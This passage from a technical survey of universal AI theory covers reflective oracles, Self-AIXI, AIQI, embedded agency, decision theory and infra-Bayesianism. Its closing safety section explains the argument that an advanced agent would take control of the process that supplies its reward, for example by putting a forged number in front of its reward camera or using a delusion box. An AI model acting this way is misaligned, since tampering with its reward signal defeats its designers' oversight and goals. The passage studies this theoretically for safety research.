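4. Extend a surviving table to the next stage, changing the old entries only slightly. If no extension survives, go back and try another table.

At every stage, rounding off a true reflective oracle gives a table that the search does not rule out, so the search can always continue. Each stage has finitely many tables, so the search backtracks to it only finitely often, and the entries converge to those of a reflective oracle. The oracle is therefore limit-computable, although nobody can tell when the search has stopped backtracking.

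This would be impossible if the oracle could solve the halting problem. Leike and colleagues proved that no program can use reflective oracles in general to decide whether other programs halt, because the random answers leave out too much information.

With a limit-computable oracle, reflective AIXI is limit-computable even when it is exactly optimal. The known result for exactly optimal AIXI with an infinite horizon is at least one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. Wyeth and Hutter point out that reflective AIXI therefore has an algorithm that can be stopped at any time for a provisional answer. They also consider it a serious limitation that the agent still has unlimited computation.

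### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans from scratch at every step. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero save some of this effort by training a policy to predict the moves their search will choose, then using that policy to guide later searches. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) takes this idea further with an agent called Self-AIXI, which plans only its next action and predicts its own later actions instead of planning them.

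Self-AIXI has the usual mixture $\xi$ over environments and a second mixture $\zeta$ (zeta) over policies that it might itself be following. Its own actions are the evidence for updating $\zeta$. After history $h$ it chooses

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_{a}\, V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h a),$$

the action with the highest expected value if the agent then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. This action is at least as good as the behaviour that $\zeta$ predicted for the present step. The self-model learns from the choice, so the next improvement starts from a better prediction.

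Catt and colleagues proved, under several assumptions, that Self-AIXI's expected value in the mixture approaches AIXI's on the histories that Self-AIXI generates. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

### The disputed assumptions

An agent that relies on a self-model can avoid the situations that would correct that model. Suppose each round of a task has two moves. Going left on the first move earns a reward of 0.3 on the second. Going right leads to a choice between up, which earns 1, and down, which earns 0. The agent knows all this, but its self-model gives weight 0.2 to a policy that goes up after going right and 0.8 to one that goes down.

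Going right is then worth only 0.2 in the current round, so the agent goes left. It would go up if it ever went right, but its record of going left provides no evidence of this. The weights never change, and the agent earns 0.3 per round forever when it could earn 1.

Catt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy". This requires that, on average, the shortfall from the optimal value after the worst available action be less than $1/\gamma$ times the shortfall after the action the agent takes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first shortfall can be at most about 11% larger than the second. In the example, the shortfall according to the self-model is 27% larger after going right than after going left. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the assumption fails only for exotic classes of environments. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption "slightly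 unnatural" and note that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

The proof also assumes that Self-AIXI's policy belongs to the class over which $\zeta$ is a mixture, but Catt and colleagues did not construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues constructed one using a reflective oracle. If $\zeta$ covers all policies computable with the oracle and $\xi$ covers all such environments, some version of Self-AIXI is also computable with the oracle, so its policy belongs to the class. Wyeth and colleagues also found that one of the original formulas is wrong because it leaves out what the agent's latest action reveals about its policy.

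The proof that Self-AIXI is self-optimizing also requires that, after every history, the behaviour $\zeta$ predicts is almost as good as that of the comparison policies. Catt and colleagues, who gave the proof, had not found any interesting classes that satisfy all the conditions.

### AIQI

Kim and Lee credit Wyeth (*Unbounded Embedded Agency*, 2025) with noticing the unjustified assumptions. They went further and removed the model of the environment too. Their agent, AIQI, is the first agent without such a model to be proven near-optimal in general environments.

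| Agent | What it predicts | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Percepts | Plans over all possible futures |
| Self-AIXI | Percepts and its own actions | Takes the best next action, given its predicted later behaviour |
| AIQI | Its own future reward after each action | Usually takes the action with the highest prediction |

AIQI predicts the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps, called the return:

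$$(1-\gamma)\bigl(r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{H-1}\, r_{t+H-1}\bigr).$$

The agent rounds each return down to a multiple of $1/M$, so there are $M$ possible values. A Bayesian mixture of hypotheses then predicts the return of each action from the history and earlier returns.

A return only becomes known $H$ steps after it begins, so the most recent returns are always missing. Kim and Lee solve this by inserting returns into the history only once every $N$ steps, where $N$ is at least $H$, and rotating among $N$ separate predictors. With $H=3$ and $N=4$, the predictor for step 13 uses the returns for steps 1, 5 and 9. The return for step 9 depends on the rewards at steps 9, 10 and 11, which the agent already has. At step 14, another predictor uses the returns for steps 2, 6 and 10.

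With probability $1-\tau$, AIQI takes the action with the highest predicted return, and otherwise it picks an action at random. This is epsilon-greedy exploration with a fixed rate $\tau$.

The true return depends on AIQI's own later actions, so AIQI also has a grain-of-truth problem. Kim and Lee solve it with a reflective oracle, which lets the hypotheses include every return predictor that a program with the oracle can estimate. The environment must also be computable with the oracle, and AIQI must be able to break ties at random.

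### How close AIQI gets to the optimum

Kim and Lee proved that AIQI is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal, which means that, with probability 1, the gap between its value and the optimal value eventually stays below any number greater than $\varepsilon$. Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility result for deterministic policies does not apply because AIQI randomizes. The table gives the required settings, both in general and for a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1.

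| Setting | Requirement | For $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration rate $\tau$ | At most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | At most 0.001 |
| Number of return levels $M$ | At least $10/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ | At least 1,000 |
| Return horizon $H$ | Smallest $H$ with $\gamma^H \le \varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | 66 |
| Period $N$ | At least $H + \log_\gamma(\varepsilon/5)$ | At least 104 |

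The proof first shows that AIQI's predictions become accurate on its own histories. Exploration gives every action a probability of at least $\tau$ divided by the number of actions, so the predictions also become accurate along every detour of up to $N-H$ steps. AIQI then nearly always takes the next action that is best if it follows its own policy afterwards. Let $\delta_1(h)$ be the small amount it could still gain by changing only its next action.

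This alone does not make the whole policy nearly optimal, because a better plan might require several changes at once. Let $\delta_\infty(h)$ be the full gap from the optimal value. Kim and Lee show that

$$\delta_\infty(h) \;\le\; \delta_1(h) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta_\infty(h')\bigr],$$

where $h'$ is the history one step later, after the action whose value would improve most if the agent behaved optimally from then on. The same inequality applies to $\delta_\infty(h')$, and so on. After $L = N-H+1$ applications, the chain gives

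$$\delta_\infty(h) \;\le\; \gamma^L + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\gamma^l\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta_1(h^{(l)})\bigr],$$

where $h^{(l)}$ is the history $l$ steps along the detour. The unknown full gap has shrunk to at most $\gamma^L$, and the remaining terms are one-step gaps that the proof has already bounded.

For the settings in the table, $L$ is 39. Five sources of loss then contribute at most 0.02 each:

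- the full gap that remains after 39 steps
- random exploration
- the rounding of returns
- the rewards beyond the 66-step horizon
- the remaining prediction error

The total is the tolerance of 0.1.

This bound applies only once the prediction error is extremely small, because the agent almost never takes any particular 39-step detour. With two actions, the proof requires an error below about $5\times10^{-130}$, and it does not limit how long reaching that takes. The theorem also doesn't cover Kim and Lee's experiments, where AIQI-CTW used only 9 or 13 return levels and a period equal to its horizon. That period is too short for any tolerance below 1.

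The result extends to discount weights that shrink faster than some geometric rate, but not to weights such as $1/k^2$. AIQI also comes within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's value in the mixture, even though AIQI itself has no mixture over environments.

Unlike Inq, AIQI never reduces its exploration. Suppose a robot running AIQI has two possible actions each time it passes a live cable, and one is to touch the cable, which destroys the robot with probability 0.01. With $\tau = 0.001$, exploration alone makes it touch the cable on at least one pass in 2,000 on average, so it survives an average of at most about 200,000 passes, however accurately it predicts the danger.

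### Learning from another policy's history

AIXI is self-optimizing whenever any policy is, so it can make good use of a history produced by another policy. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI lacks this property, because the returns in that history reflect how well the other policy acted.

In the two-move task, for example, suppose the earlier policy often went right, but then went up only 15% of the time. AIQI learns that going right returned 0.15 on average and going left returned 0.3 (ignoring the discount), so it goes left. AIXI learns from the same record that going up always earns 1, so it plans to go right and then up.

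AIQI would eventually correct this mistake after taking over, because it would go up whenever exploration took it to the right. But the self-optimizing property concerns the agent's value at the moment it takes over, and a longer record of the old policy does not improve that value.

### Repairing Self-AIXI

Kim and Lee also applied their proof to a version of Self-AIXI with epsilon-greedy exploration. They showed that this agent is asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal, where $\varepsilon$ depends on the exploration rate. The result does not assume that the agent is sensible off-policy, but the agent still needs positive weight on its true environment and on its own policy, which a reflective oracle can provide.

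In the two-move task with $\tau = 0.001$, exploration takes the agent to the right about once in 2,000 rounds, and it then goes up with probability 0.9995. If both policies in its self-model explore at the same rate, a single observation of itself going up raises the weight of the first policy from 0.2 to 0.998. Going right is then worth more than 0.99, so the agent starts going right on purpose.

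### Several universal agents

From one agent's point of view, the game and all the other agents form a single environment, so theorems about single agents can apply to groups. A policy is an $\varepsilon$-best response if its value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible against the other agents' actual policies. If every agent plays an $\varepsilon$-best response, their policies form an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

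| Agents | What they know at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal agents | The game and each other's policies | An exact Nash equilibrium exists |
| Bayesian agents | A repeated game in which everyone sees every move | Play comes to resemble an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium |
| Bayesian agents | Neither the game nor the policies | They may never reach an equilibrium |
| Thompson samplers | Neither | The probability that each plays an $\varepsilon$-best response approaches 1 |
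| AIQI agents | Neither | With probability 1, all play $\varepsilon$-best responses from some step onward |

The second result applies Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to agents with a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues had stated a version of it, but Wyeth and colleagues gave the first full proof and showed that the players do not need to know that their opponents are Bayesian. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and the first player wins if the sides match. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. Bayesian players who care almost entirely about the current round come close to this equilibrium, because their two options become equally good and the oracle breaks the tie at random.

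Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that such convergence is generally impossible. If small random amounts are added to the rewards, exact ties have probability zero, so rational players do not randomize. Each player then either fails to predict the other or passes up a chance to exploit it. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework does not allow arbitrary real numbers to be added to the rewards, and that the oracle can influence the agents' beliefs enough to make two values exactly equal.

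A grain of truth is not enough to ensure that agents play well when they do not know the game. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the rounds, while the other always shows heads and wins one third. Either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern, but both believe, because of their dogmatic priors, that any deviation would bring reward 0 forever.

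Thompson sampling avoids this trap through exploration, even if the agents do not initially know that other agents exist. However, the agents learn to predict only what happens in play and may respond badly to situations that never arise. For AIQI, Kim and Lee choose each agent's settings for a tolerance of $\varepsilon/2$ and guarantee that all agents eventually play $\varepsilon$-best responses at every step. This guarantee holds only for the chosen $\varepsilon$, whereas the same Thompson samplers work for every $\varepsilon$.

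None of these results implies that the agents reach a good outcome. Two agents that defect forever in the prisoner's dilemma are in equilibrium, although both would do better if they cooperated.

The constructions also give every agent the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate agents in the real world. They consider it more reasonable for a single agent that predicts itself, and speculate that it might also suit members of the same culture.

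*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles for agents that jointly predict their actions and percepts, and proves that these agents converge to a different kind of equilibrium. When such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, it can treat its own choice to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Cooperation can then be its best choice, although mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round.

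## Placing the agent inside its environment

AIXI interacts with its environment much as a person plays a video game. It chooses actions and receives observations and rewards, but nothing in the environment can alter its program. A real agent's program runs on hardware that the rest of the world can heat, damage or rewrite.

### Can AIXI learn to protect itself?

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the theory of advanced AI, objected that AIXI cannot represent a change to itself. In its formula, every future action maximizes expected reward. AIXI can consider an environment that stops sending percepts after an anvil hits a certain computer, but not one in which the anvil changes how AIXI chooses its actions.

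For example, a trader might offer a robot \$100 for \$1, provided that the robot's memory already contains a short program that will hand over the dollar. A robot running AIXI controls its output but not its own code, so it can never accept the offer, however long it trains. People cannot rewrite their brains on request either, so the example counts against AIXI as an ideal more than it shows a defect unique to AIXI.

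Wyeth thinks learning from experience can resolve some of these objections. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations its hardware runs, it will learn their side effects, such as heat. A harder case is a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. With numbers added for illustration, the robot can earn 0.6 per step in a clean room, or 0.8 per correct action in a radioactive one. Radiation there flips bits in its computer, so half the time it takes a wrong action and earns 0.

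In AIXI's history, the right action earns 0.8 in the radioactive room and the wrong one earns 0. AIXI plans its actions instead of predicting them, so it expects to act correctly next time. It therefore keeps returning to the room, even though it averages only 0.4 there.

Wyeth and Hutter's repaired agent, "hardened AIXI", works out at each step what it would have chosen given its past percepts, and ignores the actions it actually took. For this agent, the chosen action earns 0.8 half the time and 0 otherwise, so it attributes the zeros to the room and goes to the clean one. The repair works if a program can describe the radiation's effects.

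Training might also teach the agent not to drop an anvil on its own computer. Engineers could teach it some physics and tamper harmlessly with its hardware, so that it learns that interfering with one particular computer disrupts its actions. The simplest extrapolation is that crushing the computer would disrupt them permanently. The agent could draw this conclusion without any hypothesis in which it runs on that computer. This argument is informal, and it assumes that the agent can recalculate AIXI's choices exactly, which no real system could do.

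### When the environment can edit memory

Hardened AIXI still relies on an accurate memory of its percepts. Orseau and Ring dropped that assumption in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* by letting the environment rewrite the agent's whole memory at every step.

A deterministic agent can check its memory by recalculating its past choices. If the record contains an action it would not have taken, the record is false. But many false records pass this check. For example, after every ten steps, an environment could erase the last five from the agent's memory and change the latest remaining observation. The recorded actions would still match the agent's policy. After 1,000 steps, the agent would remember about 500 of them and its memory would have been edited about 100 times.

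A reliable clock would let the agent detect the missing steps, but the environment could instead replace the agent's history with a false one of the same length. To avoid detection, it must predict what the agent would have done in the false history. Orseau and Ring argue that a reward maximizer such as AIXI becomes predictable in some environments once it stops exploring, so the environment can swap its memories infinitely often. They argue that a knowledge-seeking agent is too unpredictable for more than finitely many swaps. They prove neither claim, and they note that a simple transformation might still turn one of the knowledge seeker's consistent histories into another.

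Editable memory also makes randomness necessary. In AIXI's setting, an agent that knows its environment always has a deterministic policy that is optimal. Orseau and Ring constructed an environment where every deterministic policy fails:

1. After each of the first two steps, the environment sets the agent's memory to the same state. It keeps its own record of the agent's second action.
2. From step 3 onward, repeating that action earns 0 and resets the memory to the same state. Any other action earns 1.

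A deterministic agent has the same memory at every step, so it repeats the same action and earns 0 forever. With two actions available, an agent that tosses a coin averages 0.5. Unlimited computing power would not help the deterministic agent, because nothing in its memory distinguishes one step from the next.

An agent that distrusts its memory has to ask which environments would have produced it, without even knowing how many steps have passed. For an agent that only observes, Orseau and Ring propose giving a memory state $m$ the probability

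$$\sum_{q} w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t\,:\,q_t=m}\gamma_t,$$

where $w_q$ is the prior weight of environment $q$, $q_t$ is the memory it writes at step $t$, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of all the discount weights. An environment that always writes $m$ contributes its full weight. With geometric discounting at 0.9, one that writes $m$ only at step 20 contributes about 1% of its weight.

If the agent also acts, its past depends on its policy, and its best policy depends on its past. Orseau and Ring avoid this circularity by averaging over all the action sequences the agent could have taken, weighted by probability, but they suspect that there is no perfect way to assign those probabilities.

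### Letting the environment run the agent

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, went further and moved the whole agent into the environment in two stages. In the first stage, a "space-embedded" agent proposes its next program at each step, and the environment decides which program it gets. An outside computer with unlimited power still runs that program. Such an agent could predict that its operators will give it new sensors or faster code, which AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine cannot do.

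Letting the environment read the agent's code is enough to rule out asymptotic optimality. Such an environment can give reward 0 forever to an agent that starts with one particular program, and reward 1 to every other agent. In AIXI's setting, the environment reacts only to actions, so an agent such as Inq can eventually find the actions that earn more. Here, the penalized agent earns 0 whatever it does, even though a different program with exactly the same behaviour would earn 1.

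A "space-time-embedded" agent has no outside computer either, because the environment carries out its computation. Let $\pi_t$ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at step $t$, and let $\rho$ be a probability distribution over how the world develops. The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$, of at most $l$ bits, with the highest value $V(\pi_1)$, where

$$V(\pi_{<t}) \;=\; \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

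In this formula, the designers choose the first program, and everything the agent does afterwards is part of how the world develops. AIXI's formula instead takes a maximum at each step.

In one example, the world is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed local rules. The utility is 1 while a particular pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. Patterns that move in from elsewhere can destroy the heart, so the best initial program may have to learn to avoid them.

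Little can be proved from a definition this general. The best program is optimal by definition, and which program that is depends entirely on $\rho$. If $\rho$ implies that nothing can damage the heart, a program that does nothing is optimal. The theorems about AIXI compare the agent's policy with other policies after the same history, but in this model the agent may no longer be distinct from its surroundings after the first step, which leaves no policy to compare.

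Orseau and Ring admit that they know far too little about $\rho$, which stands for the universe we live in. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

A less drastic change keeps the sequence of actions and percepts but lets the agent predict both. Wyeth and Hutter's "joint AIXI" applies Solomonoff's universal prior $M$ to the whole alternating sequence. It plans as AIXI does, but with the probabilities $M(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$. A hypothesis therefore gains weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as its percepts.

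Researchers had usually assumed this would fail, because the agent's actions are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can produce. Wyeth and Hutter tested the assumption on an environment where each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. AIXI learns this environment whatever actions it takes. If the hypothesis that the reward copies the action has a prior weight of 0.001, AIXI's mixture gives a million correct copies in a row a total probability of at least 0.001.

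For joint AIXI, some sequence of actions drives that total to zero, because the probability of a correct copy falls infinitely often below some fixed level less than 1. If the level is 0.9, a hundred such falls are enough to bring the total below 0.00003.

The problem arises because a semimeasure's probabilities can sum to less than 1. Suppose $M$ gives the correct copy a probability of 0.45 and the wrong one 0.001, leaving 0.549 for the possibility that the sequence ends. Rescaling the first two probabilities to sum to 1 gives the correct copy a probability of 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter proved that joint prediction with this rescaling learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions, as long as the percepts never stop. They think the result is unlikely to extend to random environments, but the question is open.

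The negative result assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. The harmful sequence is incomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would produce one like it. In the copying environment, an agent that settled on always choosing 1 would earn the maximum reward, and $M$ easily learns to predict an endless string of ones. The theorem therefore shows that joint AIXI lacks AIXI's general convergence guarantee, but it does not show that joint AIXI behaves badly.

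Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that avoids this failure. It weights each joint hypothesis only by how well that hypothesis has predicted percepts. The mixture assigns any percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's mixture does, up to a constant factor. The agent's actions no longer affect the weights, but they can still be evidence about the world within an individual hypothesis.

### Should an agent treat its choices as evidence?

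Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's own choices should count as evidence. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing \$1,000. A reliable predictor has put \$1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

Let $s$ be the hidden state of the world, here the contents of the closed box. In evidential decision theory, the probability of an outcome $e$ after action $a$ is $\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a)$. Causal decision theory replaces $P(s\mid a)$ with $P(s)$, because the action cannot change what is already in the box.

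If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential agent expects \$990,000 from one box and \$11,000 from both, so it takes one. A causal agent that thinks the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty expects \$500,000 from one box and \$501,000 from both, so it takes both.

The evidential agent does worse in the toxoplasmosis problem. A parasite makes people more likely to pet cats, and the agent would enjoy petting a kitten. Petting is evidence of infection but does not cause it. The agent refuses to pet the kitten, so it misses the pleasure without reducing its risk of infection.

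Everitt and colleagues extended both theories to sequences of actions, which splits the evidential theory into two versions. An action-evidential agent updates its beliefs on its next action only, while a policy-evidential agent updates on everything it plans to do. The causal theory has only one version, because future interventions give the agent no evidence about the present.

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
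|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | Takes one box | Takes one box | Takes both |
| Newcomb with a contract that penalizes taking both | Does not sign, takes one | Does not sign, takes one | Signs, takes one |
| Newcomb with a chance to look inside first | Does not look, takes one | Does not look, takes one | Does not care about looking, takes both |
| Toxoplasmosis | Does not pet | Does not pet | Pets |
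| Toxoplasmosis with a doctor | Sees the doctor, does not pet | Skips the doctor, does not pet | Sees the doctor, pets |

In a version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can sign a contract that costs \$300,000 and binds it to pay \$2,000 if it takes both boxes. The causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction, because signing then causes the predictor to fill the closed box. In another problem, a doctor can detect and remove a parasite for a fee. The policy-evidential agent takes its own plan not to pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it decides the visit isn't worth the fee.

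Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by the utility it brings and conclude that neither evidential nor causal decision theory is the final answer. The causal agent's decisions also depend on how the modeller describes uncertainty. If the modeller leaves every observable probability unchanged but treats the hidden state as ordinary chance, the causal agent acts like the action-evidential one. All three agents start with an accurate model of their environment, so these results don't show whether an agent could learn one.

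### A learning theory for embedded agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines the action-evidential rule with Bayesian learning. Its hypotheses are "universes", each assigning joint probabilities to the agent's actions and percepts. The agent updates its beliefs after its own actions as well as its percepts. An "embedded best response" is a policy that maximizes expected reward when each action counts as evidence about which universe the agent is in.

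Consider one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays each player 0.6 and mutual defection 0.2, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator 0. The agent believes with probability $q$ that the other player is an exact copy that will do whatever it does. Otherwise, the other player chooses by tossing a coin. Provided that the agent's own choice does not change $q$, its options are worth

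$$\text{cooperate: } 0.3+0.3q, \qquad \text{defect: } 0.6-0.4q.$$

The agent cooperates if $q$ is above 3/7, or about 43%. A causal agent defects whatever $q$ is, because defecting has a higher payoff against either move.

A universal prior raises the probability of such similarities, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description. Two copies of a 1,000-bit program might take 1,020 bits to describe, compared with about 2,000 for two unrelated programs of that length. The paper proves that, under such a prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

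The main learning theorem concerns the agent's mixture of universes $\rho$ and the true universe $\upsilon$ (upsilon), which includes the agent's own policy. Suppose that, for some constant $c>0$, $\rho$ gives every history at least $c$ times its true probability. Then, with probability 1,

$$\sup_A \bigl|\rho(A\mid h_{<t})-\upsilon(A\mid h_{<t})\bigr| \;\to\; 0,$$

where $A$ ranges over all future events. The agent learns to predict its own behaviour, the rest of the world and any other agents in it, even if they are still learning.

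The condition on $\rho$ is a grain of truth condition, which requires the prior to cover the true universe. An embedded agent has particular trouble meeting it because changing the prior changes what the agent does, which in turn changes the true universe. A reflective oracle can solve this problem. The paper also constructs an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor itself, and proves that one exists.

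Agents that meet the condition converge to an approximate **subjective embedded equilibrium**, in which each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its behaviour correlates with other agents' behaviour. Under additional conditions, the agents approach an **embedded equilibrium**, which accounts for the real similarities between them.

Under the subjective version, an agent can make lasting mistakes, because the theorem only guarantees correction of predictions about actions the agent takes. An agent that always defects never sees what its copy would have done had the agent cooperated, so it could go on believing that the copy would have defected anyway. The framework makes cooperation between copies rational for agents with suitable beliefs, but it does not guarantee that agents will form those beliefs.

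### Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI

In July 2025, months before that paper appeared, Wyeth proposed a similar agent called self-reflective AIXI. It uses a reflective oracle to predict the joint sequence of actions and percepts. With the oracle, the agent's own policy is among its hypotheses, which restores the convergence guarantee that joint AIXI lacks. Like Self-AIXI, the agent plans only its next action and predicts its later ones.

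This lets it handle the radioactive room without a special modification. It learns that half of its later actions there will go wrong and takes this into account when valuing the room. If the interference always leaves every action at least some minimum probability, the agent's estimates become accurate for all actions, and its choices become nearly optimal whenever it is in control.

As with Self-AIXI, a wrong self-model can keep the agent away from the situations that would correct the model. In Wyeth's example, an excellent swimmer never jumps into the water to reach another island because it suspects that it might choose to sink. AIXI would trust itself to swim, but it also returns to the radioactive room because of that same trust.

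Wyeth tried to prove that enough self-trust makes the agent nearly optimal, but later marked the theorem as broken. The proof fails because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it does not take. Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

The two proposals differ on how much joint beliefs matter. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treats Self-AIXI as fundamentally separate from its environment because its beliefs about itself are separate from its beliefs about the world. Wyeth argues that, with a reflective oracle, separate and joint beliefs give every history the same probability up to a constant factor. An agent with separate beliefs can then approximately learn that it is embedded, and one with joint beliefs can learn that it is not. The constant matters less as evidence accumulates, but an agent playing a single game against a copy has no time to learn, so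 its prior can still determine whether it cooperates.

### Worlds outside the hypothesis class

These convergence theorems require a grain of truth, but an agent that is smaller than its world may be unable to represent any complete and correct hypothesis about it. **Infra-Bayesianism**, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, allows hypotheses that are incomplete. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst one. In its simplest form, the value of policy $\pi$ under hypothesis $H$ is

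$$V^{\pi}_{H} \;=\; \min_{\nu\in H} V^{\pi}_{\nu}.$$

If the true environment $\mu$ is in $H$, then $V^{\pi}_{\mu}\ge V^{\pi}_{H}$. This holds even if no program can compute $\mu$ and the agent could never identify it.

One such hypothesis is that every reward copies the preceding action, and it predicts nothing about the actions themselves. It fits the adversarial sequence that defeats joint AIXI because it does not require the agent to find a pattern in its own choices.

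The guarantee sets a minimum on average reward but does not ensure optimal performance. Suppose the left lever gives an average reward of 0.6, while the right lever's average reward follows some unknowable pattern but never falls below 0.5. The agent pulls left and is sure of averaging 0.6. If the right lever actually averages 0.9, the guarantee still holds, even though the agent gets 0.3 less per step than it could have.

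An agent may have several of these hypotheses and not know which is correct. For suitable classes, a sufficiently patient agent can learn to achieve almost the best worst-case value of any hypothesis that contains the true environment. Traps can make this impossible, as they can for ordinary Bayesian agents. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also plans for the worst case, but its guarantees require the true environment to be one of its individual hypotheses.

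Wyeth considers infra-Bayesianism promising because its researchers look for algorithms with provably good properties. But Wyeth suspects that such algorithms may be poor models of a superintelligence that someone else builds, since that system might have improved its own methods beyond anything the theory describes.

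## From theorems about ideal agents to arguments about AI safety

Nobody will ever run AIXI, so theorems about it matter for AI safety only if something connects AIXI to the systems people build. Researchers make this connection by using the ideal agent as a limit that capable systems approach, as a counterexample to a proposed safeguard, as a source of definitions, or as a prediction about trained systems. A theorem strong enough for one of these uses may be too weak for another.

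### Four uses of an ideal model

A proof that AIXI is optimal does not show that real systems approach it as they improve. Genewein and colleagues offer a reason to think language models might. They argue that a model that learns to predict a huge variety of text also learns to compress it, and that perfecting this would lead to Solomonoff's universal prediction. Self-AIXI and AIQI use a predictor for most of what AIXI computes, so a good enough predictor with some planning added might approximate AIXI. Genewein and colleagues call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and acknowledge that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

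Similar performance also doesn't imply a similar mechanism. Kim and Lee's AIQI has no model of its environment, so a system could approach AIXI's performance without planning the way AIXI does.

A counterexample can refute a general claim about intelligent agents even if no real system resembles AIXI. Suppose someone claims that a sufficiently intelligent agent would understand what its designers meant and leave its reward signal alone. The delusion box is a counterexample, because AIXI has unlimited computing power and would still forge its reward once it was confident that the box existed. This does not show how often real systems would fail. Positive results are harder to transfer to real systems. An agent that is safe with unlimited computation may become unsafe when engineers approximate it, just as a perfect optimizer preserves its goal but one that makes small errors may not.

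A definition of intelligence doesn't require real systems to resemble the ideal agent, but it should not depend on arbitrary choices. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that the Legg-Hutter score does, which makes it entirely subjective. Genewein and colleagues say that they do not use the score literally. They instead define a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology.

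Prediction is the most demanding use of these theorems because it requires evidence that training produces systems that behave like the ideal agent in the relevant way. Hayashi and Takahashi suggest that their result about power-seeking in universal agents can inform discussions of whether people could control advanced AI, but the result is purely theoretical and provides no such evidence.

### Why start from an ideal agent?

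Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein based MIRI's research agenda on the idea that if people could not solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, they do not yet understand it. One of their examples was chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon explained how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly, and practical programs approximated that method.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* gives a related reason. "Future AI" is an informal concept, so researchers have to replace it with a well-defined algorithm before they can prove anything about it. The paper uses an agent called BoMAI, which would take far too much computation to run. The hope is that designers of practical systems can later reuse the features that keep BoMAI from seeking power in the outside world.

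Wyeth thinks that the philosophical objections to AIXI are overstated and that theories of embedded agents should build on it. Wyeth also thinks any rigorous theory of AI safety would probably need an embedded version of AIXI. To prevent an agent from tampering with its reward, designers have to know where the reward or utility function belongs in the agent's model of the world.

These are good reasons to study ideal agents, but they do not show that trained systems will resemble them. Shannon's method was a good guide to chess computers because programmers set out to approximate it, whereas most engineers who train language models are not trying to approximate AIXI.

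### The reward-intervention argument

In 2022, Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne used an ideal agent to argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would take control of the process that provides its reward. Cohen explains the argument and its six assumptions in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

The argument starts with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and a computer reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Since the box is always right, the problem comes from the equipment that delivers the number, not from a bad choice of goal by the designers.

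The agent can explain its past rewards with two models. In the "distal" model, the reward is the number on the box, and in the "proximal" model, it is the number the camera records. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, the two models fit the past equally well, so Bayes' rule doesn't change their relative weights.

The agent can test the models by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the agent gets the most reward by controlling what the camera sees.

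| Assumption | Does it hold for AIXI? | A change that blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | Yes, by definition | Giving it no reward, as with a knowledge-seeking agent |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Yes, by definition | Pessimism |
| 3. It does not start out considering the proximal model far less likely than the distal one | Depends on the universal machine and the task | A strong bias in the prior |
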